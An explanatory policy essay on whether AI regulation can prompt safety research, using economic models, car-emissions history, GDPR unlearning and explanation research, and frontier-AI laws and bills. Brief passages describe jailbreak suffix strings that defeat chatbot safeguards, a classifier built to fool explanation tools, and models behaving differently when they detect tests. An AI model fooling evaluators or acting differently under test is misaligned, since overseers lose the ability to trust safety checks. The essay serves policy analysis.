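# Regulation as an incentive for AI safety research: mechanisms, evidence and the tension with present-day harms

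## Why regulation might be asked to produce safety research

AI safety research produces new knowledge about how to make AI systems safe, or how to tell whether they are. Universities, charities and governments pay for some of it, and much of the rest happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators write most AI rules to limit present-day harms, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, unsafe advice and harm to vulnerable chatbot users. Some people argue that the same rules can also make companies and governments pay for safety research, and so reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death, very large damage or loss of human control from more capable systems.

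In *The Dual Imperative* (2024), Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive and a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, sorts the risks of AI into two categories. Institutional risks include biased algorithms, privacy violations, opaque models and state surveillance. Existential or catastrophic risks include malicious use, reckless racing between developers, large accidents and systems that slip out of human control. Carvão thinks that current models cannot contain the catastrophic risks and that something better has to be invented, and he mentions several experimental designs for AI systems as candidates. Because funding for such work depends on policy and its adoption by companies depends on incentives, he concludes that regulation must "create incentives for this research while addressing current issues".

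Carvão also describes a "flywheel effect", in which regulation leads firms to build safer products, which lower the risk of a disaster that would turn the public against AI. In this account, people then use AI more, wider use attracts investment, and the investment pays for further safe innovation. Carvão asserts this cycle but does not test it, and gives no figures on safety spending before or after any rule.

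At least two steps in the argument that regulation produces safety research look weak. A company may be able to comply with a rule on present-day harms using methods it already has, without inventing anything. New investment also does not necessarily improve safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, a system that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. In their model, more resources per firm always bring that system sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Real-world evidence cannot settle the matter yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026, called it too early to judge in detail how new requirements such as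 California's SB 53 affect risk management or actual harm.

### Two aims and two kinds of work

The argument combines two aims, reducing present-day harms and prompting the safety research needed to address catastrophic risk. Advocates of one aim sometimes treat advocates of the other as rivals for attention and money. Present-day harms and catastrophic risks also overlap more than Carvão's categories suggest. Carvão lists AI-made disinformation among the catastrophic risks, under malicious use, and in the same passage calls it a real and present danger.

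Whether a rule serves the research aim depends on how firms respond to it. They may respond with compliance work, which is done to meet a legal duty and prove that they met it, whether or not anyone learns something new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models that were given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, endorsing users' false beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks. The study was safety research because it showed that the benchmarks miss these errors. A developer that ran one of those benchmarks because the law required a test, and filed the score with a regulator, would be doing compliance work.

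That example concerns a present-day harm, so safety research includes more than work on catastrophic risk. Compliance and research can also overlap. If no existing test satisfies a legal duty, the developer has to invent one, and the compliance budget pays for new knowledge. Much of the case for using regulation to produce research depends on this overlap. A duty that an existing test can satisfy will produce paperwork and, at best, wider use of what researchers already know.

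### Why firms spend too little

Estimates of current spending on AI safety are crude, but they suggest that it is small. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), estimate that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts safety and alignment research at close to zero percent of world output, and calculates that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid catastrophe, even at the lowest probabilities AI experts give. The spending gap alone doesn't show a market failure, since safety research might cost less than training larger models. Showing one also requires explaining why a firm gains less from safety research than society does. The usual explanations are that the harm falls on others, that rivals copy published methods, and that competition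 rewards speed.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The victim of a sexual deepfake, for instance, suffers psychological and social harm that the company whose model produced it would not pay for without liability law. Liability law makes companies pay for some of this harm, but rarely all of it. Victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across developers, users and deployers (companies that adapt or use someone else's model in their own product). A firm also cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

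Markets give firms more reason to invest in safety when the harm falls on customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Unreliability slows sales in fields such as finance, so firms spend on fixing it without a regulator's order, because doing so gives them an edge over competitors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that deployers competing for customers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, but its model covers ordinary errors and expressly excludes catastrophic risk. Trout argues that firms have less commercial incentive to prevent rare disasters, because preventing them gives no reliable advantage over competitors.

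In support, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question listed biased decisions among its examples, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. This is thin evidence, because the survey measured opinions, not spending, and the difference came from the wording of a question. Trout's economic argument is stronger: customers can see a chatbot's mistakes every day, but not a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster.

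Copying also weakens the incentive. Safety research has high upfront costs, and it mostly produces ideas, which others can easily copy. In 2017, for example, researchers published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. Companies have refined the method ever since, and it remains central to the leading systems. Society gains from such copying, but whoever pays for the original work collects only part of the benefit, and so has reason to do less of it or to wait for someone else to do it. Trout expects the shortfall to be worst in exploratory research, where the costs come first and the results may be useful to everyone.

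Competition also makes firms lose ground for every month they spend on caution. Speed and safety draw on the same staff, money and chips, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of this contest from that of the externality. Gan models the period between an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capabilities research. If full-speed development carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, removing the contest before the externality closes over 90% of the gap in risk between the race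 and the common rule. If the probability is 25%, it closes 69%. These shares depend on which force is removed first, and averaging over both orders lowers them to 65% and 44%.

Gan took the main inputs for these percentages from a scenario, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research. The contest's large share therefore follows partly from an assumption. Gan also counts only the labs' own stakes, not everyone else's losses, which probably understates the externality. The distinction between the contest and the externality still matters for regulators, because a rule that makes each lab pay for the harm it causes doesn't change the prize for arriving first. Such a rule may still help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two competing firms, a slower pace becomes easier to sustain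 once the firms take any of society's losses into account.

A firm that promises to be careful has to keep that promise while its rivals press on. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), OpenAI announced in 2023 that a new safety team would get 20% of its computing power, then disbanded the team less than a year later. The difficulty of keeping such promises alone is one reason competing companies might welcome rules that bind them all. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

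### A simple model of one firm's choice

A small model shows how a rule could change a firm's research budget. Suppose that a firm picks its spending on safety research, r, to minimise

(1 − t)r + λ·p0·e^(−kr)·H

The term (1 − t)r is the cost of the research to the firm after a tax credit at rate t. The rest is the firm's expected cost from an accident. H is the harm an accident would do, p0 is the probability of an accident if the firm does no research, and λ is the share of the harm that the firm bears. The factor e^(−kr) is the fraction of p0 that remains after the research, and k measures how effective the research is. Returns diminish because each further million dollars removes the same proportion of a shrinking risk. Gan gives safety knowledge the same exponential form.

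The firm goes on spending until one more dollar of research saves it exactly what that dollar costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − t = λ·k·p0·H·e^(−kr), and solving for r gives

r = (1/k)·ln(λ·k·p0·H/(1 − t))

If the quantity inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the firm does no research at all.

Let p0 be 1%, H be $10 billion and k be 0.05 per $1 million, so that about $13.9 million of research halves the probability of an accident. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has an accident record from which to estimate them.

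| Case | λ | t | Research spending | Remaining accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bears 40% of the harm | 0.4 | 0 | $13.9 million | 0.5% |
| The same firm with a 20% tax credit | 0.4 | 0.2 | $18.3 million | 0.4% |
| Firm bears all of the harm | 1 | 0 | $32.2 million | 0.2% |
| Social optimum if the research also protects one identical rival | n/a | n/a | $46.1 million | 0.1% at each firm |

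In the last case the same research prevents accidents at two firms, so its value to society doubles, and the best level of spending is ln(10)/0.05, or about $46.1 million. Even a firm that bears the whole harm of its own accidents spends about $14 million less than this, because nobody pays it for protecting its rival. The firms' budgets are reasonable relative to their expected losses. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to the control of AI agents. The firm with λ = 0.4 expects to lose $40 million without research and spends 35% of that; the firm with λ = 1 expects to lose $100 million and spends 32%.

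Liability raises λ. In this example, a firm that bears a fifth of the harm or less spends nothing on safety research, so small increases in liability from a low base may have no effect. A tax credit raises t. The research budget depends on the ratio λ/(1 − t), so a 20% credit has the same effect as raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5. The credit costs the treasury about $3.7 million and yields about $4.5 million of research that would not have happened otherwise, which economists call its additionality. The firm would have spent the other $13.9 million anyway.

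A mandate sets a minimum for r. A $10 million minimum changes nothing for the firm with λ = 0.4, while a $30 million minimum makes it more than double its research and leaves it about $5 million worse off. Tsoy finds a similar trade-off in a fuller model of the AI supply chain. Minimum safety levels and fines raise investment without public funds but lower profits. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund them.

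The formula leaves out the race for market share. If every dollar the firm spends on safety research also loses it a dollar's worth of market share to rivals, each dollar of research effectively costs two. The firm with λ = 0.4 then spends nothing, and the firm with λ = 1 spends $18.3 million instead of $32.2 million.

Relabelling means counting existing or capability-building work as safety research to meet a target or win a subsidy. It is harder to add to the model, which assumes that every dollar of r is genuine. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders can observe how much computing power a lab uses more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research, and that honest safety research may advance capabilities too. A firm gains nothing under liability by renaming a project, because only a lower chance of an accident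 reduces its bill. Under a credit or a mandate, renaming can earn the firm a subsidy or help it meet the requirement. The firm with λ = 0.4 and a $30 million floor must report about $16 million more safety research than it wants to do, and it could make up the difference by relabelling work it prefers.

Uncertainty does at least as much damage. The firm in the model knows p0 and k, but real firms have to guess them. If a firm's managers believe that p0 is 0.1% rather than 1%, the firm does no research even when it bears all of the harm. Managers can easily come to believe this. Trout cites psychological research finding that people often round very small probabilities down to zero, and adds that managers who hold their posts for a few years have little reason to prepare for accidents that may happen after they leave.

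The model also assumes that research makes the firm's own product safer. Some of the most valuable work may not do so for years, if ever, such as designs that are safe from the start or methods for systems that nobody has built yet. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and identified safety by design and the safety of interacting AI systems as gaps. Such research has a k of zero for a firm's current product, so no level of liability and no tax credit below 100% will induce the firm to do it. A general spending floor would help little more, since the firm can meet it with research that serves its own products. Yet the new kinds of AI system that Carvão hopes regulation will produce largely belong to this category. In the model, only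 a rule that specifically requires this research, or full public funding, would produce it.

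## What earlier regulation did to research and invention

Governments have sometimes demanded research that firms had no commercial reason to do, by setting a limit that no product on the market could meet. Economists call this a technology-forcing rule. The regulator sets the required result and the deadline, and firms choose the technology. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) adds that someone must already have shown, in an experiment or a pilot, that the result is feasible, a condition that matters for AI. The best-documented case is the American limit on car exhaust.

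### The American car emissions rules

Car exhaust contains hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. By 1957 an industry research group had concluded that a catalytic converter was the most promising way to remove the hydrocarbons (Dexter, 1979, *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation). A converter passes hot exhaust over metals such as platinum, which speed up the reactions that turn pollutants into harmless gases. The engineer Eugene Houdry had a rudimentary version by the late 1950s, but carmakers did not install it. The government later accused them of conspiring for years to keep such devices off the market (Live Science, *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*), and the case ended in a settlement.

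California found a way to require exhaust controls without waiting for the carmakers to develop them. Under a 1963 law, the requirement would take effect within a year of the state certifying that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit controls to the 1966 models after all, using their own engine adjustments and air pumps.

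Congress went much further in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, which required cuts of about 90% in all three pollutants by 1975 and 1976. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, warning that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Chrysler's director of emission control had argued in 1969 that the industry had done enough, that the harm to health was unproven and that further cuts would cost $10 billion.

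| Limit or test result (grams per mile) | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal limit, 1970 models | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| Target in the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limit, 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Volvo test cars, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| Final limit under the 1977 amendments | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The Act let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits by a year if carmakers had tried in good faith and failed. Five firms applied, and in spring 1972 the agency refused. Engelhard, which made catalysts, contradicted its own customers by announcing that its converter had lasted the required 50,000 miles. Ford objected that the test had used special fuel and oil and the wrong driving cycle. The carmakers sued, a court ordered new hearings, and in 1973 the EPA granted the extra year. It also set interim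 limits strict enough to push firms towards converters. Congress postponed the full limits again in 1974. The EPA postponed them in 1975 over a fear of sulphate emissions that proved unfounded, and Congress postponed them once more in 1977, when it also loosened the final limit on nitrogen oxides.

Even the weakened rules raised the share of new cars with converters from zero in the 1974 model year to more than 80% in 1975. General Motors, which had spent an estimated $215 million developing converters, broke with Ford and Chrysler and defended the technology before Congress. The EPA also required cars with converters to use unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst.

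Nitrogen oxides took longer to control. The early converters did not remove them, and the usual remedies made engines less powerful and increased fuel use. Chemists had known for years that a catalyst containing rhodium could remove all three pollutants at once, but only if the engine kept the ratio of air to fuel very close to 14.5 to 1, since extra air let nitrogen oxides escape and extra fuel let the other two escape. The solution was an oxygen sensor in the exhaust, connected to a small computer that continually corrected the mixture. In early 1975 a vice president of General Motors called this three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California published the Volvo results shown in the table. The cars met the original 1970 targets, which the industry was still opposing as impossible to meet, and used less fuel than dirtier Volvos sold in other states.

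By 1981 most new American cars had a three-way converter, fuel injection or both. Engineers then found other uses for the sensors and computers in these systems. In Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016), Ann Johnson, a scholar of science and technology, describes how engineers grew tired of bolting devices onto the exhaust and began to manage combustion itself by computer, in systems that reached the market in the 1990s. Nobody in the 1970s had foreseen a computerised car. The federal limit on nitrogen oxides fell by about 98% over 30 years, although it did not drop below the original target of 0.4 grams until around 2001, about 25 years late.

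### Why the pressure worked

Carmakers faced a target in grams per mile, which any laboratory could check by running a car through a fixed driving cycle. They also had to prove compliance before selling any cars. The EPA and California certify each group of similar engines before sale, then test cars already on the road, and can order a recall at the maker's expense. The repeated delays show that the threat to shut down the US car industry was never fully believable. The interim limits came with a smaller threat that the government was willing to carry out, and they brought the first converters into use.

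Engineers also knew roughly where to look. Regulation led them to spend years on research to turn known chemistry into a cheap, durable product that worked with the rest of the car, but they did not have to discover a new scientific principle.

Suppliers mattered just as much. Carmakers had a reason to keep quiet about what was feasible, because they could expect the government to impose any stricter limit they proved they could meet. Suppliers such as Engelhard had no other car products to protect and stood to gain a large new market. Volvo and Saab, small importers with rising costs, wanted a technical advantage that would protect their American sales. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA ran its own technical assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975, so it did not have to take the industry's word.

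Patent records help test whether the rules caused the inventions. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, collected 2,098 American patents on car emission control that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell below fifty a year and stayed there until the late 1980s, then rose again as Congress prepared and passed stricter limits in 1990. In their regressions, patents rose with the cost of the required equipment in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two toughest mandates, but not in the period between. Both carmakers and suppliers responded to the mandates. A general boom in car research is an unlikely cause, because the total number of car patents did not explain the pattern.

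This is good evidence, but the study has no unregulated group for comparison, since every firm selling cars in America faced the same rules. The cost of equipment is also an imperfect measure of how strict the rules were, because it depends partly on what firms chose to invent. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the extra research displaced other projects. There is similar evidence from the sulphur dioxide rules for power plants. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, concluded that regulation, and the expectation of it, did more to induce invention there than public research spending did.

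### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules can make a country's firms more competitive by pushing them to innovate. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) separated three versions of this claim. The weak version is that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation, because firms look for cheaper ways to comply. The strong version is that firms gain more from the innovation than the rule costs them, which requires them to have overlooked profitable ideas until the rule made them search. The narrow version is that some types of rule stimulate innovation, particularly those that set outcomes and let firms choose the method.

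The case for regulation as a source of safety research needs only the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation prompts innovation. If a rule leads a company to discover how to make a dangerous system safe, the discovery may be worth having even if the company loses money on it. The strong form, that innovation more than repays the cost of complying, has fared badly. The review *Productivity and environmental regulation* found that most of the evidence shows a rather negative effect on regulated firms, and *The Porter hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) still described the findings as conflicting.

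Jaffe and Palmer examined American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. They asked whether an industry did more research after its spending on pollution control rose, using the equation

log(R&D) = β₁·log(value added) + β₂·log(government R&D) + β₃·log(earlier compliance spending) + industry effect + year effect

The industry effect removes permanent differences between industries such as steel and electronics. These differences would otherwise make compliance spending and research appear to move in opposite directions, because high-technology industries do a lot of research and produce relatively little pollution. The estimate of β₃ is about 0.15, so a 10% rise in compliance spending is followed by a rise of roughly 1.5% in research spending. The same approach found no statistically significant relationship between compliance spending and patents, with coefficients of about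 −0.01.

The gap between spending and patents is the most useful result here for AI policy. Firms may have spent more and discovered no more, or they may have moved their researchers onto compliance problems that yielded little worth patenting. The gap may also come from limits in the data. The patent office classifies inventions by technology, not by the industry that made them, so it would probably credit a digital fuel-injection controller developed by General Motors to the electronics industry. The data on compliance costs also cover pollution from factories but not product rules such as the exhaust limits, so the study leaves out the most famous success of technology-forcing. Still, a government that judged an AI rule by companies' reported spending on safety research could call the rule a success without knowing whether the research had produced any knowledge.

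There is less evidence on the narrow form. *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) compared 14 countries between 1990 and 2015 and found that taxes and tradable permits raised private environmental research, while emission standards had no significant effect. The coefficient of 0.325 implies about 38% more research for each one-point rise in an index of how strict the taxes and permits are. A plausible explanation is that a tax rewards every further reduction in emissions, whereas a firm that meets a standard can stop. But the sample has only 176 observations, including just one from one country, and the five earlier studies contradict one another. The car rules suggest that standards can sustain research if the government keeps tightening them.

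### Rules that reduce or narrow invention

Regulation can also discourage research that has nothing to do with the harm in question. In France, labour law becomes much more demanding once a firm has 50 employees. The firm must, for example, set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, followed 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms are generally more likely to hold patents, but the share of firms with patents dips just below the 50-employee threshold.

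Firms near the 50-employee threshold might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how firms responded to growth in foreign markets, which individual firms could not control. Firms generally innovated more when these markets grew, but those just under the threshold responded much less, apparently because success would have pushed them over it. This is stronger causal evidence than Jaffe and Palmer's industry averages provide.

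Their model shows why the effect concentrates there. Firms grow by inventing new product lines, and the labour rules act like a tax τ on the profits of any firm with at least n̄ lines. A firm one line short of n̄ that invents another will pay the tax on all its lines, not just the new one. Compared with a small firm's, its innovation per line therefore falls to

(1 − τ·n̄)^(1/(η − 1))

where η measures how quickly research costs rise. For a firm already above the threshold, the corresponding figure is (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)). With the values Aghion and colleagues use (a tax of 2.6%, about 14 lines and η of 1.5), innovation per line is roughly 60% lower just below the threshold and 5% lower above it. Across the economy, they estimate a loss of 5.7%. The loss appears only in incremental patents, since a firm that is going to cross the line anyway has reason to aim for something big.

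This is consistent with the car case. The Clean Air Act created a market for a particular kind of invention, while French labour law required no invention and only made growth more expensive. Like the French law, AI laws often apply only above a threshold, which is set in computing power or revenue. A company competing to build the most capable model will probably not stay below the threshold to avoid some paperwork, but a smaller one might.

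A rule can also favour the wrong technology. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give nuclear power as an example. Researchers were investigating dozens of reactor designs in the 1950s. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to fit those designs. Light water reactors became dominant worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency. Something similar but milder may have happened with the catalytic converter. Honda and Chrysler had engines that burned fuel cleanly enough to do without one, but neither approach spread far once the limits on nitrogen oxides tightened. Bryan and Teodoridis see the same danger in AI. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, did not mention large language models.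 A cap on model size could block research on larger models that might be easier to control.

### Erasure, explanation and computer science

The closest precedents in computing come from European privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. Removing data from a trained model is harder than deleting a database entry, because each training example slightly altered a great many of the model's internal numbers. Retraining the model without the example would work, but it would be very expensive. Researchers in machine unlearning are looking for cheaper ways to remove an example's influence.

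*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed one of the best-known methods for removing a person's data from a trained model. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. When someone asks for erasure, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on that person's data, starting from a copy saved before the data was added. On two simple datasets, this was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining. The method guarantees removal, but the developer must build the system this way from the start, and developers of large language models generally train one model on all their data. Other researchers therefore adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data to be removed.

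Many unlearning papers cite the right to erasure as their motive, but a citation in an introduction is weak evidence that the law caused the research. Cao and Yang published the paper that gave the field its name in 2015, three years before the GDPR applied, and they also wanted to remove data that attackers had planted. Europe was already debating the "right to be forgotten", so anticipation of the law could have had an effect, as it did with the sulphur rules. Comparing countries can't settle the question, because computer scientists in California and Beijing read the same regulation as those in Paris. The law probably supplied a well-defined problem and an argument for funding, and some of the work would have happened without it.

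Unlearning research has met the legal need only in part. In a 2024 complaint, the privacy group noyb said that OpenAI had declined to correct a false date of birth in ChatGPT's answers, saying it could not, and had offered only to block output about the person. Blocking is compliance work that uses existing tools. Approximate unlearning is also hard to verify, because training with and without a given example can lead to the same model, as Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022. Inspecting the finished model therefore cannot prove that the example is gone. Researchers have since tried to use unlearning to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry, which would make it a tool against catastrophic risk. But when Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained "unlearned" models on some of the deleted facts, the models recovered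 88% of their original accuracy on the others, which showed that much of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

Explanation duties produced a vaguer problem. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, such as a refused loan. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Meanwhile Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell designed a method with the law in mind, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). It looks for the smallest change in a person's circumstances that would have changed the decision. If x describes the applicant, f is the model and y′ is the desired result, the method searches for an alternative x′ that minimises

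w·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an alternative that fails to produce the desired result, w sets the weight of that penalty, and d measures how far the alternative is from the real applicant. The output might be that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £5,000 more. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not sufficient. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result, which is very close to this method.

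Here the research fits the legal duty unusually well, but European law had less to do with the wider growth of explainable AI. The US defence research agency DARPA announced a large programme on it in 2016 for military reasons, and engineers wanted such tools for finding faults. An explanation can also meet the legal duty and give an applicant a usable answer without helping the regulator understand what the model does. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a deliberately biased classifier could be designed so that two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, made it look harmless.

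### What AI safety has in common with car exhaust

Some of the conditions that helped in the 1970s hold for AI. A handful of wealthy companies build the most capable models, and markets such as California and the EU are too valuable for them to abandon. Outside firms already sell filters and testing services, so a stricter rule would have some commercial support. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) lists 12 conditions that affect the outcome and advises regulators to check whether the ones they cannot control are favourable before setting a target. For AI, whether those conditions are favourable depends heavily on which harm the rule addresses.

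The Clean Air Act precedent is encouraging for some present-day harms. A regulator could specify a set of attempts to make an image generator produce sexual deepfakes of real people, count the successes, and require the rate to fall every year. Engineers already know several ways to reduce it. For catastrophic risk, nobody has a working prototype that, like Houdry's catalytic converter, needs only money and pressure to become a product. Carvão hopes that regulation will lead to new kinds of AI system, which would be more than the Clean Air Act achieved. The car rules also had force because cars needed approval before sale, and AI systems mostly face no such requirement. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they plan to assess and reduce severe risks, but it sets no limit on how much risk a model may pose.

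The greatest difference between car emissions and AI safety is that researchers have no agreed unit, like grams per mile, for the chance that a system will escape human control. They also cannot sample disasters as the EPA samples cars on the road, so they rely on indirect tests. A system can score well on these and still behave badly, as the warm-sounding chatbots did when they passed standard benchmarks but gave worse medical advice. Even a precise measure can fail once companies know how the test works. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to switch on their full pollution controls only under test conditions, and regulators took years to find out. AI models can increasingly tell a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and may behave differently even if nobody programmed them to cheat. Until researchers can measure the danger more reliably, a technology-forcing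 limit on catastrophic risk would mostly reward developers for passing the test.

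## Testing, disclosure, audit and access duties

Legislators who cannot yet set a limit on catastrophic risk can still require developers to show how they assess and reduce it. A duty to show that a model is safe creates demand for methods of showing it, and for better methods if the existing ones are too weak.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a Chinese standard for generative AI services that creates little demand for safety research. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The standard may make chatbots safer, but any competent developer can already run that test.

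### From legal text to a research problem

A duty concerning biological weapons is harder to meet. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed, would require large frontier developers to assess whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. One such risk is that a model gives someone "not publicly available" help with a biological weapon. To count, the help would have to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

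The condition about public availability determines what kind of test the developer needs. A virology exam would measure the model's knowledge, but not whether people can learn more from it than they could elsewhere. To test that, researchers can give one group of volunteers internet access and another group internet access plus the model, and compare the results. The volunteers cannot build a weapon, so they work on harmless tasks that require similar skills. Researchers do not know how well success on those tasks predicts success with a real pathogen. To find out, they would have to study which steps stop amateurs, and every developer could use the answer.

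A model may know how to help and still refuse. Developers therefore use red teams, testers who try to get dangerous answers out of it. Some researchers have trained models to produce strings of apparently meaningless characters that defeat a chatbot's safeguards when a user adds them to a request. A red team that finds no such weakness has not shown that none exists. Suppose that testers make n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% gives

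p ≈ 3/n

so 3,000 failed attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about one in 1,000. Millions of people use these models, and attackers copy whatever works, so the real assurance is weaker still. China's standard would be far too loose here. If a model refused 95% of dangerous requests, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Better assurance would require automated attackers that improve as fast as the models do, or methods that examine a model's internal workings instead of sampling its answers.

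For the largest developers, the bill also calls for an outside verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. No existing test can answer that question. Researchers would have to work out, for example, how to estimate the probability of disaster from a red team's success rate. A verifier could also just guess, so whether the duty leads to research depends on how much evidence the regulator requires.

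### What the laws and bills require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. All nine call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. They differ on whether anyone outside the company must check the work.

The table below also includes two California laws from September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of one, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the official digest of the other. The reporting deadlines and fines for the state frontier laws come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

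| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published July 2025; the AI Act duties behind it have applied since August 2025 | Safety framework, state-of-the-art evaluations, incident reports | Expected, with exceptions | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
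| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Similar to SB 53; report incidents within 72 hours | Optional, with disclosure | $3 million for a repeat violation |
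| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by June 2026; counted among state laws by September | Similar to the RAISE Act | Mandatory independent audit | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | State designates expert verifiers | No developer has to hire one | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registry due by January 2029 | Auditors must register and meet independence rules | Regulates the auditors themselves | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
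| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026; not passed | Duties increase with the developer's size | Mandatory for the two upper tiers | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The Illinois bill was still awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about it. By mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois, along with California and New York, as a state with a frontier safety law.

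CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resemble industry practice became law. New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. A law that copies current practice can stop a company from abandoning that practice, but it creates little demand for new methods.

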